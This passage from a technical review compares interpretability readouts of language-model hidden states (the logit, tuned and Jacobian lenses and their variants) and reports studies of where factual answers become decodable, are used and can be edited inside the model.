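If the last layer adds (4, 0) on every prompt, this does little harm. But suppose the last layer is where the model retrieves the city, so it adds (4, 0) only when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. The matrix A(ℓ) can then learn to map the direction for "Eiffel Tower" onto the one for "Paris", and the lens will show the answer before the model has retrieved it. The erasure test wouldn't detect this, because erasing the "Eiffel Tower" direction would change both the lens's reading and the model's answer, just as erasure would if the lens were reading a city that was already there.

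Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed this behaviour in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the raw sequence of a fluorescent protein. Their own lens, described below, showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts, while the tuned lens mostly gave the next letter of the sequence. On an arithmetic prompt whose intermediate results were nine and then seven, the tuned lens did show "nine", but ranked it below predictions of the final output.

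They also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant b(ℓ), which is the same for every prompt. When they removed that constant, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. A constant can improve the average prediction by raising the probability of common words, but it carries no information about the hidden state.

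This complicates a result from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), which applied the tuned lens to four open models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, such as "the", compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them using the context.

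The logit lens gives nearly the opposite result on the same hidden states. In early layers, its top tokens are mostly outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to decoding failure, since rare tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary and an arbitrary readout will usually produce one.

They ran two checks on the tuned lens. In the first, its average probability for each token matched the final output's average, but a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the average distribution would also pass. In the second, they retrained the lens with the weight of the token "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the training loss favours frequent tokens, though the check covers only one token. Neither check separates the hidden state's contribution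 from that of the constant b(ℓ). Gurnee and colleagues studied a different model, so their finding may not carry over to Pythia. Removing b(ℓ) and repeating the measurement would show whether it does.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' alternative, published in July 2026, is the Jacobian lens. It replaces the trained map with a measurement of how small changes at one layer affect the last layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, in which the number in row i and column j gives the change in output entry i per unit of change in input entry j. Here, the input is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the last hidden state at the same position or a later one, t′. The lens averages these matrices:

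J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts,

and then applies the usual output step:

jacobian(h(ℓ)) = softmax( U N( J(ℓ) h(ℓ) ) ).

If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses that concept in that prompt. Averaging over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each is meant to isolate the general tendency. Averaging over later positions allows for concepts that the model may express several words later. The top words in the reading are therefore those that the hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, across a wide range of contexts.

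In the toy model, the rest of the computation rotates the state back and adds (4, 0). The derivative of a constant is zero, so the Jacobian contains the rotation but not the addition. The three lenses read the same state, (−1, 3), as follows:

| Lens | State passed to the final norm | Top word and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−1, 3) | Rome, 0.95 |
| Tuned lens | (7, 1) | Paris, 0.91 |
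| Jacobian lens | (3, 1) | Paris, 0.85 |

The Jacobian lens corrects the drift without adding the later update. Neel Nanda (2026) explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Regression, which the tuned lens resembles, predicts what the last layer will probably contain, given that the model is processing something to do with basketball. That prediction includes everything that usually accompanies basketball. The Jacobian estimates which words would become more likely if the hidden state contained very slightly more "basketball". Nanda argues that this change is too small to set off the further processing that a real thought about basketball would.

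The Jacobian lens leaves out constant additions and dampens effects that vary with the context, but it can still show an answer before the model has computed it if the later step that produces the answer is consistent enough. For example, if a later layer converts "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris" by a smooth rule that is the same in every context, the rule's derivative becomes part of the average the lens uses.

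### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover two-step facts, prompts in other languages, short passages that suggest an unnamed concept, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. An intermediate counts as recovered for a given k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The score combines the results for a range of k values, and a lens that always ranked the intermediate first would score 1.

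The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and unnamed concepts and large for the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing from the poems and the passages about unnamed concepts, where the next token is only a line break or a full stop.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers erased the intermediate's direction from the hidden states. On two-step facts, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing either other lens's direction. Swapping one intermediate for another also changed the model's answer more often when the researchers used the Jacobian lens's directions.

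The order changes when the test is how well each lens predicts the model's own next token, so a single ranking of the lenses would be misleading. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens is worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", since they didn't design the lens to anticipate the output.

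In the same comparison, none of the three lenses gives meaningful readings in layers 0 to 33, roughly the first third of the model. From about layer 38 to layer 58, the Jacobian lens recovers intermediates that the logit lens mostly misses. From about layer 62 to layer 92, the logit lens finds them too, and its readings converge with those of the Jacobian lens. In the last few layers, all three show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the "workspace", after a theory in neuroscience in which many specialised processes share a common store of information. The Jacobian lens is useful whether or not the analogy with that theory holds.

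Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens scores single tokens. On a transcript involving blackmail, its top readings include "black" and "ext", the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". To read longer words, the researchers built a "template lens". It averages the hidden states from passages that end just before a given word appears, then uses that average to recognise the word elsewhere. It has a vocabulary of about 12,700 words and reads "blackmail" as a whole word. But it sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

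### How far the results hold

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the review at Anthropic's request and accepts that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens. But Nanda points out that when Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of the Jacobian lens that counts only effects on the current position, it did only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from counting effects on later tokens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well come up later in the sentence.

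This suggests that drift was not the main reason the logit lens did worse on these tests, though the tests may understate drift's effect. They count an intermediate as recovered if it appears at any layer, and it often appears in the logit lens's readings too by the later layers, where drift is small. Gurnee and colleagues report that even the current-position version gives visibly better readings in earlier layers, but the scores wouldn't reflect that.

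Nanda and two colleagues also repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with new prompts suited to its abilities. They reproduced the results for other languages and misspelled words. They counted the unnamed concepts as a success, despite poor scores, because related words ranked much higher than others. They did not reproduce the results for poetry and arithmetic, and Nanda says errors in the replication or the weaker model may explain this. For two-step facts, exchanging the final answers worked better than exchanging the intermediates, so that test gave no clear evidence of an intermediate step.

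The evidence from small models is even weaker. An informal test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This alone is unsurprising, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which is harder to dismiss because its averaging over later positions should have helped.

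The GPT-2 test didn't cover intermediate steps that a model doesn't state. A developer tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, tested these in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens. But its scores were still low, at 0.039 on poetry (against 0.031 for the logit lens) and 0.053 on unnamed concepts (against 0.003). This may be because small models carry out fewer of the unstated steps that the Jacobian lens is good at finding.

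### What an average Jacobian can miss

If hidden states followed a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, Stein's lemma would make the average Jacobian equal to the matrix from a least-squares regression, and the two methods would differ only in the regression's constant term. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject this equivalence because real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also note, with examples from four open models, that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them.

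Their own account splits the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v into three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_position(v) · ρ_context(v).

Here, a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the last layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The position factor is high if the effect is similar on every later token, and the context factor is high if it is similar in every prompt. Suppose the effect always has size 2 and is the same on every later token. If the change raises the logit of "Paris" in three quarters of prompts and lowers it in the rest, the average effect is 1, and the context factor is 0.5. If the prompts split evenly, the average is zero, and the lens misses the direction completely, however much the model relies on it.

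The theory correctly predicted which features the lens would favour in almost all of the small two-layer transformers that Ostrow and colleagues trained on artificial sequences, but they didn't test it on other kinds of model. If it holds for large models, the Jacobian lens will be good at finding concepts with a stable role, such as the topic of a document, and poor at finding information whose effect depends on the question in the prompt. Some factual knowledge could be like this. For example, the year a tower opened might have little effect on the output until the model is asked for it.

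### Improving the early layers

Two later methods try to get clearer readings from early layers. *R-lens*, a 2026 post, is based on the idea that errors build up as derivatives are calculated backwards through the model. It keeps the Jacobian lens's formula but simplifies the calculation, for example by treating the number each norm divides by as a constant. On the "Jordan" token of a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens shows it only at layer 20. On "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th.

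The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. In nearly all the models, erasing the R-lens's directions also reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than erasing those of the Jacobian or logit lens. So early layers hold more readable information than the original Jacobian lens suggests. But as with an early "Paris" from the tuned lens, the map may supply an early "basketball" when the model has represented only that the text is about Michael Jordan. The erasure test can't rule this out, because the model needs to identify Jordan in either case.

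Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens in a short October note in *Circuits Updates*. The original Jacobian lens averages derivatives from all positions with equal weight, although some are very noisy. To reduce this noise, the J++ lens groups similar hidden states, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard groups with poor readings. It also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it recovered intermediates more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. The J++ lens still applies one matrix per layer to every prompt, so it should still have difficulty with information whose effect changes with context.

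### Choosing a lens

The tuned lens is the best choice for finding out when a model's next-word prediction settles, because it predicts the model's output most accurately and its readings are less biased than the logit lens's. In early layers, it is worth checking how much of a reading comes from the constant b(ℓ), and an early answer does not prove that the model has already retrieved it.

The Jacobian lens is better suited to finding a concept that the model has computed but isn't about to output. In factual recall, it is therefore most useful at the subject position, where the answer may be several words away, and loses much of its advantage at the last position, where the answer is the next token. Fitting the lens also takes little data or compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for it to outperform the other two lenses, and Nanda fitted one to a model with 397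 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 processors.

The logit lens is still a sensible first choice for the later layers of a model on which it is known to work, since it requires no fitting. In an early layer, a failure to read the answer with it is weak evidence that the answer is absent, and Patchscopes or a trained probe may still recover it. The layer at which an answer first becomes readable depends on the lens as well as the model, as the 16-layer gap for "basketball" shows. A claim that a model has a fact "by layer 20" therefore means little unless we know which readout was used.

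## Where factual answers become readable inside the model

Much of the work on factual recall builds on a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, who combined the logit lens with experiments that disabled parts of a model. They gave the model sentences to complete with a single fact, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). Their findings therefore cover only successful recall in two models that are now old.

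### Three stages of recall

To find out when information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to chosen tokens. They blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, so that the information was less likely to get through at a neighbouring layer. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first and then the subject.

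They applied the logit lens to the subject position to see what it holds by then. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". They scored these readings by the attributes rate, the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject position, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the middle and upper layers it was well above the rate at the other positions they checked. In GPT-2's embeddings, before the first layer, the highest rate among a subject's tokens averaged only 19.3%.

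The early MLPs add most of these attributes. When Geva and colleagues set the outputs of early MLPs at the subject position to zero for ten consecutive layers, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88% on average. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. They call this first stage enrichment. It can't depend on which attribute the prompt asks for, because the subject position comes before the relation.

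In the second stage, information about the relation reaches the last position. In the third, attention extracts the requested attribute from the subject position. Geva and colleagues projected each layer's attention output at the last position onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, attention outputs produced an extraction in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When they blocked attention to the subject, the rate for attention outputs fell to 30.2%. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since the rate fell by up to half when they gave the attention components the subject's hidden states from early layers.

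Some associations seem to be stored in the attention heads. Geva and colleagues found, for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head whose weights place the answer among the ten strongest matches for one of the subject's tokens. This is only an approximation, because the analysis applies the head to plain token embeddings, while in the running model the head receives enriched hidden states.

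The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so part of the rise in the attributes rate could come from the lens improving with depth. Geva and colleagues think this can't explain all of the rise, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate. This problem also affects the knockout results less, because they compare readings from the same layer. But zeroing outputs in ten layers gives the remaining layers unfamiliar inputs, which may cause some of the 88% drop.

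The components' roles also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important for factual associations in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token factual answer needs more layers to settle than the tokens after it. This makes sense, because once the model has written "Wash", continuing with "ington" requires hardly any recall. Studies that score only the first token therefore measure the part of the answer that needs the most layers. How many more layers it needs is less certain, because the tuned lens may show "ington" before the model has computed it.

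### Contributions that add up

Geva and colleagues describe the last position as querying the subject position for one attribute. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found a less selective process, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8B. Its prompts had the form "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and it counted the model as correct if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens.

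They used direct logit attribution, which divides a logit among the model's components. Because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, they could also divide each head's share between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. In a "subject head", the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens do. In a "relation head", the ratio is reversed, and "mixed heads" fall in between.

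Subject heads extract the same kind of attribute whatever the prompt asks. For example, a subject head raises the logit of "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the logits of many countries, or many sports, by amounts that hardly depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the leading relation heads, the model did no worse on average, although early results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Mixed heads act as both subject and relation heads, and MLPs also raise the logits of many of the answers that fit the relation.

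A small example shows how two imprecise contributions can produce one precise answer. Suppose the subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", both of which go with the Colosseum, and the relation heads add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain", both of which are countries:

| Contribution | Logits: Italy, Rome, Spain | Probabilities: Italy, Rome, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads alone | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
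| Relation heads alone | 2, 0, 2 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |
| Both | 5, 3, 2 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |

Neither group of heads can pick out Italy by itself. The 68.2% extraction rate counts only prompts where the answer is the top token in the output of a single layer's attention. If the two groups' contributions came from separate layers, neither would reliably pass that test, even though the model answers correctly. This may explain some of the prompts on which Geva and colleagues found no extraction. Chughtai and colleagues saw many wrong candidates, both other countries and other facts about the subject, high in the model's final ranking, which is consistent with an additive process.

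If many components contribute to an answer, individual components may not be interpretable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether this is true of individual MLP neurons. They used the Jacobian lens to examine what each neuron adds to the output, whereas much earlier work had described only the texts that activate a neuron. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activations doesn't mention John.

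Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that the model recalls the fact through several paths that a researcher can read. Switching off one path may therefore leave the answer unchanged even if that path contributes to it. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, the drift that Belrose and colleagues measured in whole hidden states may overstate how much the directions of individual concepts change.

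### Answers that the lens misses at the subject position

Before attention extracts the answer, the logit lens usually ranks it well below the top tokens at the subject position. Geva and colleagues looked up the answer's rank in the subject's hidden state for each extraction and found an average of 999.5. That is in about the top 2% of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, but a heatmap of top tokens would not show it. A few very poor ranks may have skewed the average, so the typical rank could be better.

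The lens has three disadvantages here. It ranks candidates for the next token, and the word after "The Eiffel Tower" is more likely to be "is" than "Paris". An enriched state also contains many attributes, and the lens puts them in one list without indicating which the prompt will need. Finally, representational drift may prevent the lens from detecting the city.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore built a separate readout for each relation. Let F(s) be the last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, regarded as a function of the subject's hidden state s at some earlier layer. F includes all the attention and MLP computation in between, so it is far from linear. Near any particular subject, however, a first-order approximation may work. Averaging such approximations over eight example subjects s(i),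 with J(i) for the matrix of derivatives of F at s(i), gives a linear relational embedding:

LRE(s) = β W s + b,

W = average of J(i), and b = average of [ F(s(i)) − J(i) s(i) ].

This resembles the Jacobian lens, except that the derivatives come from prompts about one relation and the constant b is kept. W alone underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, and the factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, compensates for this. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the model's normalisation steps, which discard changes in the length of a vector.

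In the toy model from earlier, suppose the subject state is (1, 3) for the Eiffel Tower and (3, 1) for the Colosseum. The logit lens wrongly reads them as "Rome" and "Paris", each with a probability of 0.85. If the matrix W for "is in the city of" swaps the two entries, with β = 1 and b = 0, it turns the tower's state into (3, 1) and the Colosseum's into (1, 3). The same readout then gives the right city for each. A different relation would have a different W and could extract another attribute from the same states.

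Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J. The relations covered facts, common sense, linguistic knowledge and social biases. They kept only the facts that the model completed correctly and measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the readout's top token matched the model's. In 48% of the relations, the readout gave the model's answer for most subjects.

The readout was more faithful than the raw logit lens in all four categories. It also beat a readout that only adds a constant to the subject state, a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples, and a linear relational embedding applied to the subject's token embedding. The last comparison shows that the readout needs an enriched state, not just the subject's name.

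For some relations, none of the methods worked well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear readout matched its answers more than 6% of the time. A model can therefore answer correctly even when none of these readouts recovers the answer from the subject position. The readouts did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such answers may be too numerous for a model to encode linearly at one layer, so it retrieves them in several steps.

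Even when the readout works well for a relation, it may work only in some layers. For athletes and their sports, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then deteriorated sharply. This decline disappeared when the prompt was a bare list, such as "LeBron James basketball", in which the sport immediately follows the name. Hernandez and colleagues infer that in later layers, information about the next word replaces the subject's stored attributes at the subject position. When the next word is the sport, the sport therefore remains readable.

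They also checked that the model uses what the readout finds. To make GPT-J treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, they computed the change in the subject state that should move the output from "trumpet" to "guitar":

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o),

where o and o′ are the last-layer states for the old and new answers. In practice, they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. For almost all relations, this edit changed the model's answer more often than the readout had predicted it. Across relations, edit success and faithfulness correlated at 0.84, with settings chosen for the best edits.

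### The attribute lens and prompts that state a falsehood

Applying the relation's map to any hidden state h, and then the model's usual output step, gives the attribute lens:

attribute(h) = softmax( U N( β W h + b ) ).

One attribute lens shows where a model represents somebody's sport and another shows the same person's university. Hernandez and colleagues applied both to "Bill Bradley was a" and obtained a separate map of the same hidden states for each. (Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton.)

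They then tried the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J say something false. One type stated twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and began the sentence a third time. The other stated the falsehood once and followed it with an instruction to repeat it exactly. Each type had 11,891 prompts, all about facts that the model would have completed correctly without the distraction. The lens read the last mention of the subject, here "England". The figures below are the share of prompts for which the true answer ranked first, or at least in the top two or three:

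| Readout and type of prompt | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output, falsehood repeated | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Attribute lens, falsehood repeated | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Model's output, instruction to repeat | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Attribute lens, instruction to repeat | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The model almost never gave the true answer, but the lens ranked it first on more than half of the prompts. The lens's failures don't necessarily mean that the falsehood had displaced the fact, because linear readouts are unreliable for many relations even without distractions. When the prompt repeated the falsehood, the model's output still ranked the true answer second in nearly a third of cases.

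Enrichment depends largely on the subject's name, so "England" may bring up London whatever claim about Oslo appears in the surrounding text. The comparison shows that the association survives a misleading context, but not that the model represents the statement about Oslo as false. It also can't separate what the model believes from what is true, because it includes only facts the model gets right without the misleading context.

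### Which relations a linear readout can recover

In the October 2026 study that supplied the first-token figures above, Rohweder and colleagues asked why linear readouts work much better for some relations than for others. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear relational embedding matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries when the relation was the capital city, but for only 7.5% of people when it was the father. They propose that the difference depends mostly on what is already prominent in the subject's hidden state, rather than on some relations being more linear.

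They tested the idea with an "entity lens", which uses no information about the relation. It averages derivatives over other entities of the same type, such as other countries, in the neutral prompt "… is known for". Its main version applies these derivatives to the difference between the subject's state and each reference state:

entity(s) = average of J(i) (s − s(i)).

For each relation, they scored how high this lens ranked the model's own answers. Across 28 relations with named entities as subjects, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear relational embedding. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they controlled for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer tokens are. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject.

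In six other models, the correlation was lower, from 0.43 to 0.69. The raw logit lens was a poor predictor in OLMo-3-7B (0.21) but a better one than the entity lens in Qwen3 8B (0.79 against 0.66). The attributes rate of Geva and colleagues had correlations close to zero or negative in every model. A linear readout is therefore no more likely to recover facts from a subject state that shows many related words in the logit lens.

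Another experiment separated the parts of the linear relational embedding. Rohweder and colleagues use a slightly different form, in which β also scales part of the constant, and rewrite it as

LRE(s) = average of F(s(i)) + β · average of [ J(i) (s − s(i)) ].

The first term, called the anchor, is the same for every subject. The second depends on how the subject differs from the references. If β is too small, the anchor dominates and the readout gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

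For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the anchor for capitals with the subject term for largest cities. This combination gave the correct capital for 12 countries, the same number as the original readout, while the anchor alone gave none. The anchor seems to specify the relation, while the subject term seems to supply information about the country that works for either relation. This division resembles the one Chughtai and colleagues found between relation heads and subject heads, but it describes an approximation to the model rather than the model's own components.

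The entity lens predicts which relations are linearly decodable, but it is much worse at predicting which individual facts are. Within a relation, the rank it gave a fact's answer had a median correlation of only 0.24 with the rank from the linear relational embedding. One reason is that the model sometimes confuses the subject with another entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the entity lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top five tokens, which fits the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", its output included "machining" and "CNC", the abbreviation for computer-controlled manufacturing. In such cases, a readout that disagrees with the dataset may accurately reflect what the model retrieved about the wrong entity.

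The results are correlational, and Rohweder and colleagues chose the settings of each linear relational embedding on the same subjects they scored, which probably inflates its measured faithfulness. The prediction also doesn't hold for relations with very few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, because a linear readout can succeed without the answer being prominent. Relations with hundreds of nearly unique answers, such as people's fathers, are another exception, since the readout fails almost regardless of the subject state.

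### Two-step facts

A model can complete a prompt such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" in two steps, first identifying the spider and then recalling how many legs it has. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for the first step in Claude models. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers before the model answered "8".

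To find out whether the model relies on that representation, they exchanged it for another animal. Each word has its own direction in the Jacobian lens. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", its pseudoinverse V⁺ measures how much of each the hidden state contains. The intervention exchanges the two amounts:

c = V⁺ h, and h′ = h + V ( swap(c) − c ).

If a hidden state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside these two directions stays the same. After Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every position, the model answered "6".

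On 50 such prompts, they replaced the intermediate with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top token in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The spider result might instead arise because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6". The intervention would then be swapping the answers directly, and the model might never have used the spider as an intermediate step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate step or the answer at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If the intermediate swap worked only by changing the answer directly, it should take effect at the same depth as the answer swap. In the successful trials, it took effect about 17% earlier, as one would expect if the model first identifies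 the animal and later uses it to find the number.

Another experiment represented the intermediate without using the Jacobian lens. To get a vector for an intermediate such as China, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Because the questions varied, the vector is unlikely to contain one particular answer.

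They then split the vector into two parts. The first, a combination of 25 Jacobian lens directions, typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, about the same as the 60% for ordinary lens directions. Swapping the much larger remainder worked on 28%, but on only 6% when the researchers held the intermediate's lens coordinates at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers writing the concept back into the lens directions.

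The same swap can also change several facts. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Success was highest for countries and low for number words, whose directions were only weakly present in the hidden states before the swap. The effect on several facts is further evidence against a single hidden answer, but it is weaker than the timing result, because a "China" direction could overlap with the directions for "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

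Evidence from other models is mixed. Nanda's replication gave no clear evidence of an intermediate step. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a model's computation through individual neurons and reached a result similar to that of Gurnee and colleagues. When the model was given a city and asked for the capital of its state, they found small sets of neurons that represented the unnamed state, and they could change the output by steering those neurons.

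Two-step recall also depends more on the Jacobian lens's directions than some simpler tasks do. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Removing them from the largest set of layers tested reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test. The number of steps doesn't fully explain this difference, because the removal also left Sonnet 4.5 well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on free-response trivia questions.

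### Stored, decodable, used and editable

A statement such as "the model has this fact at layer 20" can mean at least four things, each with its own test:

| Claim about a layer | A typical test |
|---|---|
| Its weights store the fact | Remove the layer's output and see whether the information disappears |
| The fact is decodable there | Apply a lens or probe to the hidden state |
| The model uses the fact there | Change the hidden state, or block access to it, and see whether the answer changes |
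| The fact is editable there | Change the layer's weights and see whether the model gives a new answer |

A fact can be readable at a layer that did not supply it, because each layer adds to what earlier layers have produced. For example, the attributes that the logit lens finds at layer 40 of GPT-2 mostly come from much earlier layers. A model can also use information that a readout misses. The logit lens ranks the answer only around 1,000th at the subject position, yet blocking attention to the subject can cut the answer's probability by more than half.

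Information that can be decoded from a model may still have no effect on how it does a task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the Jacobian lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever they asked about the passage. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping the model's representation of "Spanish" for "French" across the question changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap, so it must have represented the language in some other way for that task.

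Where a fact is stored is harder to establish, and researchers have often inferred it from causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first ran the model on a prompt and recorded its hidden states. Next, they perturbed the subject's tokens so that the model lost the answer. In a third run, they kept the perturbation but restored one recorded hidden state. If the answer returned, that state was enough to recover it. The states that were most effective at restoring the answer were at the subject position in the middle layers.

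Causal tracing tests which hidden states the model uses to produce an answer. A hidden state restored at layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers have added, so the result doesn't identify which of them supplied the fact. Geva and colleagues distinguish causal tracing, which is meant to locate information, from their own method of blocking attention, which is meant to trace where information travels. Their knockouts pointed to MLPs in earlier layers than causal tracing had, and to the attention heads that extract the answer.

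Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing MLP weights in the middle layers, but successful edits may not show that the facts were there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that edits also work in layers where causal tracing doesn't place the fact, and that the tracing results didn't predict which layer would be best to edit. Geva and colleagues cite this discrepancy as a motivation for their study.

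The finding is less surprising given that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. In the toy model, suppose an early layer supplies the fact about the Eiffel Tower and leaves the state at (3, 1), which the lens decodes as "Paris". A researcher could edit a later layer so that it adds (−2, 2) whenever it detects the tower. The state would become (1, 3), and the model would output "Rome", even though the later layer held no information about the tower's location before the edit. A successful edit shows that a layer can override a fact, which many layers that never stored the fact could also do.

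## When hidden layers hold a different answer from the output

Later layers can override what earlier ones supplied, even in an unedited model. For example, on more than half of the prompts that led GPT-J to repeat a falsehood, the attribute lens still ranked the true answer first. In several other studies, readings from hidden layers were also more accurate than the model's answer. The model seems to move away from a better answer in some of these cases, but in others the probe itself may account for some of the extra accuracy.

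### Examples with wrong labels

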